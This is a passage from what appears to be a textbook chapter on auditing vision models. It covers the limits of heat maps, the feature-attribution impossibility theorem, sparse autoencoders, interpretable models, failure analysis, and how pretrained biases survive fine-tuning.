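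Results also differ between kinds of model. *Attention Without Grounding* compared maps with the regions radiologists had marked, and used occlusion to check whether the highlighted patches affected the output. In the audit, every vision-language model (one that handles text as well as images) failed at least one of three tests, while the classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three. Larger models don't seem to produce consistently better maps, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

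### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Developers often want a heat map to find out whether a model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heat maps help detect shortcuts when the developer doesn't know what to look for.

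They took hand X-rays from a bone-age dataset and pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto every X-ray of a child before puberty. They trained networks on these images, then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to X-rays that a network had placed in other age groups and counting how many switched to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as relying on the tag if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. They repeated the experiment with a striped pattern or a blurred background in place of the tag, and also on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM.

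When the tag was in the image and the network relied on it, the maps highlighted it. On the bone-age task, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, also resembled the ideal map, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 on the bone-age task and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dog photographs. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

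A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may well look only at images without it. For such images, the team compared the maps of networks that relied on the tag with those of normal networks and concluded that the maps gave no sign of the problem. The numbers don't clearly support this conclusion, because for three of the four methods the similarity on the bone-age task was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. But a developer who has bought a model has no normal version to compare it with, and a difference between two maps wouldn't necessarily point to the tag.

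*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) offers some support for Grad-CAM in particular. The network had learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". On images without the square, Grad-CAM's hottest point still fell on the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. An attentive user might find that odd and investigate. However, the demonstration tests only one very simple shortcut, and the textbook warns that the tools catch such things "only if you know to check".

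Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and asked how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were told which shortcuts to watch for. With no explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been told about the shortcut. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been told about the shortcut and given results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has chosen in advance.

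Heat maps can also do harm. In experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Those who had seen uninformative explanations did worse than those who had seen none.

### An impossibility result

Experiments can't rule out that a better method would solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can't be relied on, however carefully someone applies them. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Both compare the image with a baseline, such as an all-black picture. Both are complete, meaning that the attributions of all features add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. They are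 also linear, meaning that if the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone.

With a single feature, completeness alone is enough to cause trouble. Let the feature be the brightness of a hospital's marker, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.8 in the X-ray. Its attribution must then be f(0.8) − f(0), whatever the model does in between. Here are three invented models, each with a score of 0.5 for this X-ray:

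| Model | Score as brightness rises from 0 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly brighter marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.5 | 0 | None |
| B | Falls from 0.5 to 0.3 at brightness 0.6, then rises, reaching 0.5 at 0.8 and 0.6 at 0.9 | 0 | Score rises |
| C | Rises from 0.1 to 0.5 at brightness 0.6, then stays level | 0.4 | None |

Models A and B have the same attribution but respond differently to a change in the marker. Models A and C respond in the same way near the actual X-ray but have different attributions. A feature with an attribution of zero can therefore still affect the score, and more of a feature with a positive attribution may not raise it.

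The general theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near a given image, such as "ignores the marker" and "responds to it", and who uses only the attribution to do so. Let the sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of noticing a response when there is one, and the specificity the guaranteed chance of reporting none when there is none. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

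and a coin toss does equally well, at 0.5 for each. The proof needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie, at least partly, outside the range of values the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions are correct.

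The guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, including contrived ones like B that training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, but so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and another method, LIME. These experiments tested single pixels, whereas people read heat maps by region. The proof extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't show how often region-level maps of real networks mislead. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion or Grad-CAM, because their values needn't add up to the difference from a baseline.

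Changing the feature and running the model again does work. Suppose the score can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the score when the feature varies by up to 0.05. With n random trials on one feature, the chance of detection is at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% for five trials, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of runs needed rises steeply as features are added. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for the ten pixels of a small watermark.

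Later research has added detail without overturning the theorem. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) shows that Integrated Gradients has a tighter limit on its error if the baseline is close to a healthy version of the same patient's scan instead of a black image. This requires someone to produce a good healthy version. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately proves that when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, ranking them by importance cannot satisfy all the properties users want, including faithfulness and stability.

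### Where maps have helped

Heat maps have nevertheless exposed real faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the search but was right only 82% of the time on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the team found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Accuracy rose to 90% after they added female doctors and male nurses.

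The two best-known cases are similar. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In all three cases, the shortcut was visible in a specific part of the image, and people could see at once that it was irrelevant. The team with the doctor and nurse model also knew that the model was underperforming, and the stereotype was familiar.

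Subtle shortcuts are harder to spot in heat maps. In *Mask of Truth*, SHAP maps showed that a model looking for enlarged hearts used pacemakers, a shortcut doctors can easily understand. When the researchers removed the heart from the X-rays, the maps highlighted places at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. According to the study, maps of single images may also miss noise from a particular scanner altogether. Delzer and Bender tried to automate the search by clustering large numbers of maps, hoping that each cluster would correspond to a different strategy of the model. This worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. Once somebody had identified the shortcut, however, correction methods that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't.

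### What a buyer can infer from a highlighted marker

Suppose a hospital is considering a pneumonia classifier, and its heat maps for several X-rays are brightest at the metal marker in the corner. The hospital could reasonably suspect that the classifier uses the marker to recognise where an X-ray was taken, since pneumonia rates can differ widely between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* used X-rays from several American hospital systems, and 34% of those from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, which it did almost perfectly, and its heat maps highlighted the marker. These heat maps show that a network can recognise a hospital by its marker, but they don't show that a pneumonia classifier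 does so, because they came from the network trained to identify hospitals.

The bright marker is only a lead for the buyer's classifier too, because maps often highlighted a tag that the network ignored. The buyer can test this by covering the marker, or replacing it with another hospital's, on a few hundred X-rays and comparing the scores. If the scores change consistently, and covering a similar patch elsewhere has no such effect, the classifier relies on the marker. This test needs only the classifier's outputs. *RoentMod* applies the same idea to diseases. It adds signs of a disease to a healthy X-ray, measures how the model's outputs change, and then uses heat maps to check whether the added signs caused the change.

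A dark marker on the heat map is even weaker evidence than a bright one. At a hospital where pneumonia is rare, a classifier that has learned the shortcut will treat the marker as evidence against pneumonia. The last step of Grad-CAM discards such evidence, so the marker looks irrelevant even when it lowers the scores of patients who are ill. A buyer who has the weights can reverse the sign of the gradients and recompute the map. A buyer without them can use occlusion, as long as the results include patches whose removal raises the score.

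The classifier may still be relying on which hospital took the X-ray, even if covering the marker changes nothing. When the researchers divided X-rays from the National Institutes of Health into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Because so many regions contain this evidence, an occlusion map could be almost blank even for a classifier that depends heavily on where the X-ray was taken.

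## Internal features: reading what the network represents

When an occlusion map misses a shortcut, an engineer with the weights can look for it inside the network. If some pattern of activations stands for "taken at Mount Sinai", the engineer could find which X-rays produce that pattern, then remove it and see how the pneumonia scores change. This work tries to establish what the model represents in general, whereas a heat map covers one decision about one image. It requires white-box access, which a vendor has to all of its own models but a downstream developer usually has only if the vendor publishes the weights.

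### From single units to dictionaries of features

Researchers began with one unit at a time. In feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation a:

image ← image + η · ∂a/∂image

This is like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The resulting image may be full of curves or something like dogs' snouts. It shows only what drives the unit to an extreme. Zimmermann and colleagues found that this is a poor guide to how the unit responds to other images.

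Somebody also had to look at each picture and name it, so other researchers automated the naming. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the resulting programs. Network Dissection (2017) compares the regions where a unit is active with regions people have labelled, so it can only use names from those labels. MILAN (2022) writes a free-form description of the regions where the unit is active. CLIP-Dissect (2023) takes a list of possible names from the user and picks the best match using a model that relates images to text. But a polysemantic unit may have no good name, because it responds to several unrelated things.

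### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features among the directions in a layer's activations, so a feature can involve many units. It has two parts. The encoder turns the layer's activations x into a longer list z of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here W is a grid of weights, b and c are constants, and each d is a direction in the layer. The m directions together are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

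L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which grows with the total strength of the features and so pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The vision model stays the same throughout.

The layer with two units and three features from the discussion of superposition shows why the second term matters. An image with fur and a wheel at full strength has the activations (0.5, 0.87). Suppose that the dictionary already contains the right directions for fur, wheel and lettering. Because the three cancel out when added together, several sets of strengths rebuild the activations exactly:

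| Fur | Wheel | Lettering | Reconstruction error | Sparsity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2λ |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5λ |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5λ |

The first row is correct and has the lowest loss. But if all three features are present at full strength, the activations are (0, 0), and the loss is lowest when the SAE detects no features. Both loss terms are then zero, even though the answer is completely wrong. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's features.

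Researchers have varied this design in many ways. A TopK SAE drops the sparsity term, keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A matching-pursuit SAE picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next.

All of these describe one layer at a time. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, instead rebuild part of each layer's output from features found in that layer and all earlier ones. This lets an investigator see how much each layer contributed to the final representation. In versions of CLIP with 12 layers, the contributions of the four most important layers were enough to recover the original accuracy, and removing the most important one did substantial damage.

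### Naming a feature and testing the name

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied the whole procedure on a small scale. Sharma fine-tuned a pretrained convolutional network to recognise 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage divides an image into a 7 by 7 grid, with 768 activations for each cell. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the activations from nearly 400,000 cells. The SAE reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations of new images.

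Sharma named each feature by looking at the 50 image patches that activated it most. One feature responded mainly to the struts between a biplane's wings, another to the passenger windows of airliners, and a third to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s. The names were approximate, since the landing-gear feature also responded to engines.

Sharma then tested eight features in two ways. In the first test, Sharma blurred the part of the image where the feature was strongest, a block of up to 3 by 3 cells. This changed the predicted aircraft family in 22.0% of images, compared with 4.5% for a random block. In the second test, Sharma left the image unchanged, set the feature to zero in all 49 cells, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the network. No prediction changed, and the score of the correct family fell by 0.1 on average, compared with 4.5 in the blurring test.

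Blurring removes everything in nearly a fifth of the image, so its effect can't all be due to one feature. The classifier may also have several features that carry similar evidence, in which case it can still use the others when one is removed. Sharma concludes roughly the same and adds that suppressing features one at a time may understate the importance of the wider concept. The eight features were chosen by hand, so they may not be typical of the other 8,184. Still, a feature can have a sensible name and matter very little to the classifier's decision.

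The same procedure works on the templates of a face-recognition system. *SCOUT* (2026) trains an SAE on templates, links its features to attributes of faces, and changes one feature at a time. A separate model turns the altered template back into a picture so that people can see the effect. This is relevant to man A, whose photograph scored 0.71 against the shop camera's still. Apart from the scaling for length, the score is the product p · g of two templates, and an SAE splits the first of them into features:

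p · g = b · g + z₁(d₁ · g) + z₂(d₂ · g) + … + remainder

An engineer could in principle list the features that contributed most to the 0.71. The list would help the officer only if those features could be reliably named, for example as a beard or a type of jaw, and if the part the SAE failed to capture was small.

### Whether the scores measure interpretability

Nobody can inspect every feature of a large dictionary by hand, so SAE developers rely on automatic scores. Many of these scores, such as reconstruction error, are only indirectly related to whether people understand the features. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a more direct score from research on language models and compared it with the usual ones.

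They first train an SAE on the activations for patches of images. A captioning model then describes each cell of a 4 by 4 grid laid over the images that activate a given feature most. A language model reads the captions for five of these images, along with the feature's activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence explanation of the feature. The language model then predicts the activation in every cell of ten other images, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random, using only the explanation and the images' captions. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

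The language model wrote that one feature of a model that had processed bird photographs responds to green vegetation. It predicted values of 9, 8, 4, 9, 9 and 5 for six of the cells, while the true values were 5, 5, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The correlation over all cells was still 0.76, one of the better results, because correlation is not affected by predictions being too high overall. But the examples the language model saw before writing the explanation included a patch of blue sky that activated the feature as strongly as a leaf did. An explanation can therefore score well even if it leaves out part of what the feature responds to.

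The team checked the language model's scores against people's. Participants saw examples for two features, one for branches and one for water, described what they thought activated each, and predicted activations in new images. The analysis used 16 of the 21 participants because the team excluded those who gave vague explanations or none. For the 14 images that could be analysed this way, the correlation between the people's scores and the language model's was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This suggests some agreement, but the interval is wide and both features were easy to name. The study can't show whether the score is reliable for obscure features, which auditors most need help with.

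Chiaburu and colleagues then trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three designs, three vision models and three sets of photographs. All 27 reconstructed the final activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance. Their average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Only three pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of these correlations ran opposite to the theory behind SAEs. For instance, SAEs are meant to have few active features and little overlap between directions, but the sparser SAEs had directions that overlapped more.

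The new score didn't correlate with the monosemanticity score either, which measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. On bird photographs, the raw units of the vision model DINOv2 scored higher than SAE features on monosemanticity (0.060 to 0.050) but lower on the new score (0.28 to 0.35), so the SAE made the model easier to interpret only by the new score.

Some of these results may be due to the particular SAEs used. For each patch, the ordinary SAEs kept about half of their 12,288 features active and the TopK ones kept a fifth, or nearly 2,500. The vision models represent a patch with at most 768 numbers, so neither design was usefully sparse. The matching-pursuit SAEs used about 100 features per patch and had the highest interpretability scores, averaging 0.35 against 0.26 for the ordinary design and 0.08 for TopK. The captions also lose visual detail,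 so a low score can mean that the captioning model failed rather than that the feature is obscure. These problems don't explain the disagreement between metrics as easily, so a buyer can't conclude much from a single interpretability score supplied by a vendor.

### Random features and human labels

Another way to test a score is to check whether an SAE that has learned little can achieve it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which an essential part was random, much as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had randomised networks to test heat maps. In one version, the dictionary's directions were random and training couldn't change them. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed. In the third, the dictionary's directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

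On language models, these constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at isolating known concepts in single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model. The third version is not quite as random as it sounds, because a direction that moves by 37 degrees can reach an overlap of 0.6 with a feature it didn't overlap with at the start. But if the usual tests barely distinguish such an SAE from a trained one, passing them is weak evidence that the trained one has found real features.

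The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check whether SAEs recovered them. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Almost all the features recovered were the most common ones. If SAEs for vision models behave the same way, an audit could easily miss a shortcut that appears in only a small fraction of images.

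In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on vision models. They used photographs in which people had labelled objects or attributes of birds, such as a striped belly. For each label, they looked for the feature, or the group of up to three features, whose activity best matched it. But a feature can match a label because it responds to something else in the same photographs, as a feature for reeds would match a label for water birds. They therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, for example the same bird with a plain breast and with a spotted one.

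The test checks whether the matched features switch on and off as they should. In an invented example, the team edits 100 plain breasts to make them spotted. The features for "spotted" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, a net change of +0.35. The features for "plain" switch on in 10 pairs and off in 30, a net change of −0.20. The score is the first net change minus the second, which is 0.55 out of a maximum of 2.

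Trained SAEs did clearly better on this test than an untrained SAE or random activations, both of which scored close to zero. They also matched the labels better. By contrast, the monosemanticity score hardly changed when the team replaced a trained SAE with an untrained one, and another common metric was higher for the untrained one. So SAEs learn something about images that corresponds to human concepts, but some of the metrics in use can't detect it. However, an untrained SAE is an easy baseline to beat, and the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with one random part were much harder to beat.

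Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less correctly when the attribute changed, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Even the best SAEs performed well below a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of one attribute. The embeddings contained the information, but no small group of features isolated it. A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut and can label examples of it will probably learn more from a probe, and an SAE is useful mainly for shortcuts that nobody has thought to label.

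### Features that exposed a shortcut

The most thorough positive result comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers and annotated about 6,600 features by hand. Early layers had features for colours and lines, and later layers had features for parts and objects, such as the foreheads of various animals. The researchers and 16 people without experience in the field also rated features and raw units without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the raw units in every layer, although the middle layers were harder to interpret than the rest. One middle-layer feature responded to the narrow space between two objects.

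The researchers then connected the features across layers. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the category score through features in the next layer, and kept only the most influential ones. In seven ImageNet categories with known shortcuts, this consistently led them to the shortcut. For "freight car", three features in the second-to-last layer represented containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti was the shortcut, since many of the freight cars in ImageNet have it.

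The researchers removed the graffiti feature and its equivalents for the other categories, then tested the model on pairs of images. One image showed the real object and the other only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a freight car. The unmodified model gave the real object the higher score 85.4% of the time, and the edited model 90.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The researchers examined one image per category, and their result came close to the 91.7% reached by a method that analysed all the training images of each category.

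This seems to conflict with Sharma's result, where removing a feature changed no predictions. The results probably differ because Sharma picked recognisable and varied features, while the researchers here picked ones they had estimated to be influential. They also measured whether the model ranked two images correctly, which a small change in score can affect. However, their test had an advantage over a real audit because other people had already reported the seven shortcuts, and the researchers started from images that contained them.

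*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to do without this advance knowledge. Its method automatically flags a feature if the model relies on it for a category but the two rarely occur together. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it flagged features for "freight car" and "hummingbird". The method needs images in which the shortcut and the category appear separately. In a collection where nearly every freight car has graffiti, graffiti would look like a legitimate sign of one.

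Medical data often have this problem. In an example from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a classifier is supposed to detect a collapsed lung, but every patient with one in the training data also has a chest drain fitted, so the classifier can succeed by detecting the drain. Because the two always occur together, counting how often they do can't reveal the fault. The audit instead relies on an AI agent. The agent receives the five training X-rays that activate a feature most, with the relevant patches highlighted, and an explanation of how the classifier might use a shortcut. It therefore has information about what kind of shortcut to look for, as did the participants who rejected the dog-breed classifier in the study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues.

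### Models built to be readable

SAEs and heat maps are used to explain a model after it has been trained, whereas an inherently interpretable model has a structure that people can follow from the start. The best-known argument for such models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She concludes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

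Her first premise is that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful. If an explanation reproduced everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% it gets wrong. The failures of heat maps support this premise. But an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about what it covers. For instance, a hospital can learn one reliable fact about its classifier by covering the metal marker.

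Rudin also argues that explanations often leave out what the user needs. A heat map shows where the evidence is but not how the model uses it. In her example, a picture's heat map for "husky" looks much the same as its map for "flute". Features inside the network improve on this, since "graffiti" is more informative than a bright patch on the side of a wagon. But the tests by Klotz and colleagues suggest that many features don't correspond neatly to anything people have a word for.

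Her third premise concerns the people who use the output, such as judges and doctors. They have to combine it with facts the model never received, and may need to notice a mistyped number. Both are much easier if they can see how each fact entered the calculation. The premise is convincing for a score based on age and previous convictions. It applies less directly to images, because pixels aren't entered by hand, but a radiologist still has the patient's history and needs to know whether the model's finding already accounts for what is visible in the scan.

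Rudin's argument depends most on her claim that interpretable models needn't be less accurate. She reports that simple models often do as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure. Photographs don't come with such quantities, so an interpretable vision model still uses a deep network to turn pixels into something meaningful, and only the steps after that are readable. Two designs of this kind are common.

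A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Suppose a bird's head resembles a stored picture of a cardinal's crest with a similarity of 3.0, and its wing resembles a stored wing with a similarity of 2.0. If the weights are 1.2 and 0.9, the score for "cardinal" is 1.2 × 3.0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 5.4, and the user can look at both pairs of pictures. On photographs of 200 bird species, these networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were built on, and combining several of them made up the difference.

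But the similarity comes from an ordinary deep network. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that barely visible changes, such as those from image compression, could greatly alter which parts counted as similar. So the network may be comparing compression traces when the user thinks it is comparing crests.

In Sharma's summary, a concept bottleneck model first predicts human-defined concepts and then predicts the category from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues applied this design to knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The network estimated features such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and a final step graded the arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagreed about the spurs could correct that value and get a new grade. The bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network on knee X-rays and two or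 three percentage points less accurate on bird images. They also required someone to label the concepts in the training images.

The concept labels can also mislead. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), found that the estimates carry information beyond what their labels describe. A value of 0.62 for "bone spurs" instead of 0.60 might encode something else about the X-ray that helps the final step, and a doctor could not tell. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, in *SUB* (2025), tested such models on generated pictures of birds with one unusual attribute, such as a familiar species with the wrong breast colour. The models often failed to identify the changed attribute. They seem to have learned partly to recognise the species and infer the colour from it, although the design is supposed to make them identify the attributes first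 and infer the species from those.

Rudin's conclusion covers a vision task only if someone has built a readable model that performs as well and whose concepts hold up under such tests. That may be achievable for knee X-rays, because doctors already grade arthritis by a short list of signs. It's much harder to see what the list would contain for face recognition, since people can't say exactly how they recognise a face. Rudin also makes a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A vendor could do that without disclosing its weights, and a buyer would then know how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds.

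## Failure: what goes wrong in a model someone else trained

Suppose a pneumonia classifier gives an X-ray a score of 0.12. The hospital's threshold is 0.5, so the software labels the X-ray "no pneumonia". The patient has pneumonia, so the output is wrong, but whether the model has failed depends on what the hospital required. If the model had to catch 90% of pneumonia cases and it catches 92%, it meets the requirement despite this error.

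*Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) defines a failure as behaviour that is incorrect with respect to the requirements, and a bug as the cause of a failure. No model is right every time, so a usable requirement has to name a measure, a minimum value and a set of test images. Even then, people can disagree about whether a particular output is a failure. One practitioner in the study would accept a kitchen labelled "dining room" if the model gave 60% to dining room and 39% to kitchen. Another pointed out that what people call a dining room varies between cultures.

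A general-purpose model such as DINOv3 comes with no requirement about pneumonia, so poor pneumonia detection is a failure only if a downstream developer chose to use the model for that purpose. If the developer never wrote down a requirement, people will judge the model after an accident by a standard that nobody set beforehand.

Gao and colleagues define an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour that results in immediate harm, including harm that somebody causes deliberately by exploiting the model. By this definition, the missed pneumonia isn't a failure if a radiologist catches it in time. The definition suits a study of past incidents, but a buyer who wants to find problems before anyone gets hurt has to start from requirements.

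### One wrong output, five causes

The score of 0.12 could have come about in at least five ways. The details in the table are invented.

| Cause | What an investigation would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered error | The model misses 8% of pneumonia cases, and the missed X-rays have nothing in common | A better model, or a lower threshold at the price of more false alarms |
| Systematic failure | The model misses 35% of cases on X-rays from portable machines and 5% on all others | More training images from portable machines, or a rule against using the model on them |
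| Shortcut | The score rises to 0.70 when someone covers the metal marker in the corner | Retraining on X-rays in which the marker does not predict the diagnosis |
| Installation fault | The hospital's software inverts the brightness before the image reaches the model | Correcting the software |
| Use outside the intended scope | The vendor sold the model for adults, and the patient is two years old | Another method for children |

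An average can hide a systematic failure. Suppose 1,000 patients have pneumonia and 100 of them were X-rayed with a portable machine. The model misses 35 of these 100 and 45 of the other 900, so it misses 80 in all, or 8%, the same overall rate as in the first row. A hospital that lowered the threshold for everyone would get more false alarms among patients X-rayed with other machines, where the model already misses few cases.

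The five causes can overlap. A shortcut usually produces a systematic failure, because the marker lowers the score of every patient from the same hospital. A developer who notices only that the model does badly on that hospital's X-rays might add more of them to the training data. If nearly all of the added patients are healthy, adding their X-rays strengthens the shortcut.

When people use a model outside its intended scope, the model may be working exactly as the vendor promised. The scope also covers what people do with the output. Gao and colleagues mention two problems that better training wouldn't have fixed: employers dismissed staff based on an AI system's decision that no one had reviewed, and people used software for medical purposes although it had no medical certification.

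The score is 0.12 in all of these cases, so the hospital cannot use it to tell them apart. To find the cause, it has to compare many images, change the image and run the model again, or check how the software prepares the image. The cause also determines who can fix the problem. The hospital can change a threshold or stop using the model on children, but only someone with the weights and suitable X-rays can retrain it.

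### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, showed that a supplied model's faults can persist after fine-tuning even when the downstream developer chooses the new training images carefully. They began with a simple model that makes the reason easy to see.

Suppose a model scores "dog" from two properties of a picture, a snout and a small yellow square:

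score = w₁ × snout + w₂ × square

In the vendor's training pictures, squares happened to appear with dogs, so the vendor's weights are 2 for the snout and 3 for the square. The developer now trains the model further on pictures without any squares. For a picture x with the label y (1 for a dog, 0 otherwise), each step changes the weights by

w ← w − η · (p − y) · x

where p is the probability of "dog" that the model currently gives. Every change is a multiple of the picture. Since the square's value is 0 in all the developer's pictures, w₂ never changes. The snout's weight might end up at 1.4, but the square's is still 3, and a cat next to a yellow square still gets 3 points towards "dog". The developer removed every square from the data and thereby made sure that training could not correct the weight. With real photographs, a small training set always leaves some patterns untouched in this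 way, because each image has more pixel values than the set has images.

Deep networks are more complicated, so the team tested them too, mostly with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained the network on the dataset, and adapted it to several other tasks whose training images had no squares. On every task, adding a square to a picture turned correct answers into wrong ones more often than it did with a network pretrained on clean pictures. This happened most often when the team trained only a new final layer for the new task, and less often when they fine-tuned all the weights. A few marked pictures in the pretraining data were enough to cause the problem, and adding more did not consistently make the adapted model worse.

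To correct the bias, the team also tried putting squares on the new training images at random, so that the squares predicted nothing. This removed the bias when all the weights could change, but part of it remained when the network was frozen and only a new final layer was trained.

Yellow squares are artificial, but more natural biases behaved similarly. In one experiment, dogs always appeared with people in the pretraining photographs, but cats did not. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the model's choice between cat and dog still depended heavily on whether a person was present. In another experiment, old men and young women were over-represented in the pretraining faces. After fine-tuning only on women, half of them old and half young, the model still tended to call men old. With the pretrained network frozen, even training on faces balanced by both sex and age didn't remove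 this tendency.

Because the researchers had exaggerated these two biases by selecting the photographs, they also looked at biases that ordinary ImageNet models already have, such as associating yellow circles with tennis balls. They adapted such a model to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, none of which is tennis balls. Yellow circles skewed the adapted model's answers, even after full fine-tuning, but not those of a model trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Users rarely paste yellow circles onto their photographs, so the experiment shows that a bias can persist but gives little evidence of how often it causes errors in practice.

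Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They too found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, both when a sensitive attribute such as sex is correlated with the label and when a group is under-represented. But relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data corrected these biases, often with negligible loss of performance. This agrees with what happened to the yellow squares under full fine-tuning. Both corrections require the developer to know which bias to correct, and a developer adapting a model to recognise ships and frogs would have no reason to think of tennis balls. A developer who can only train a final layer on a vendor's embeddings may not be able to remove a bias completely even after finding it.

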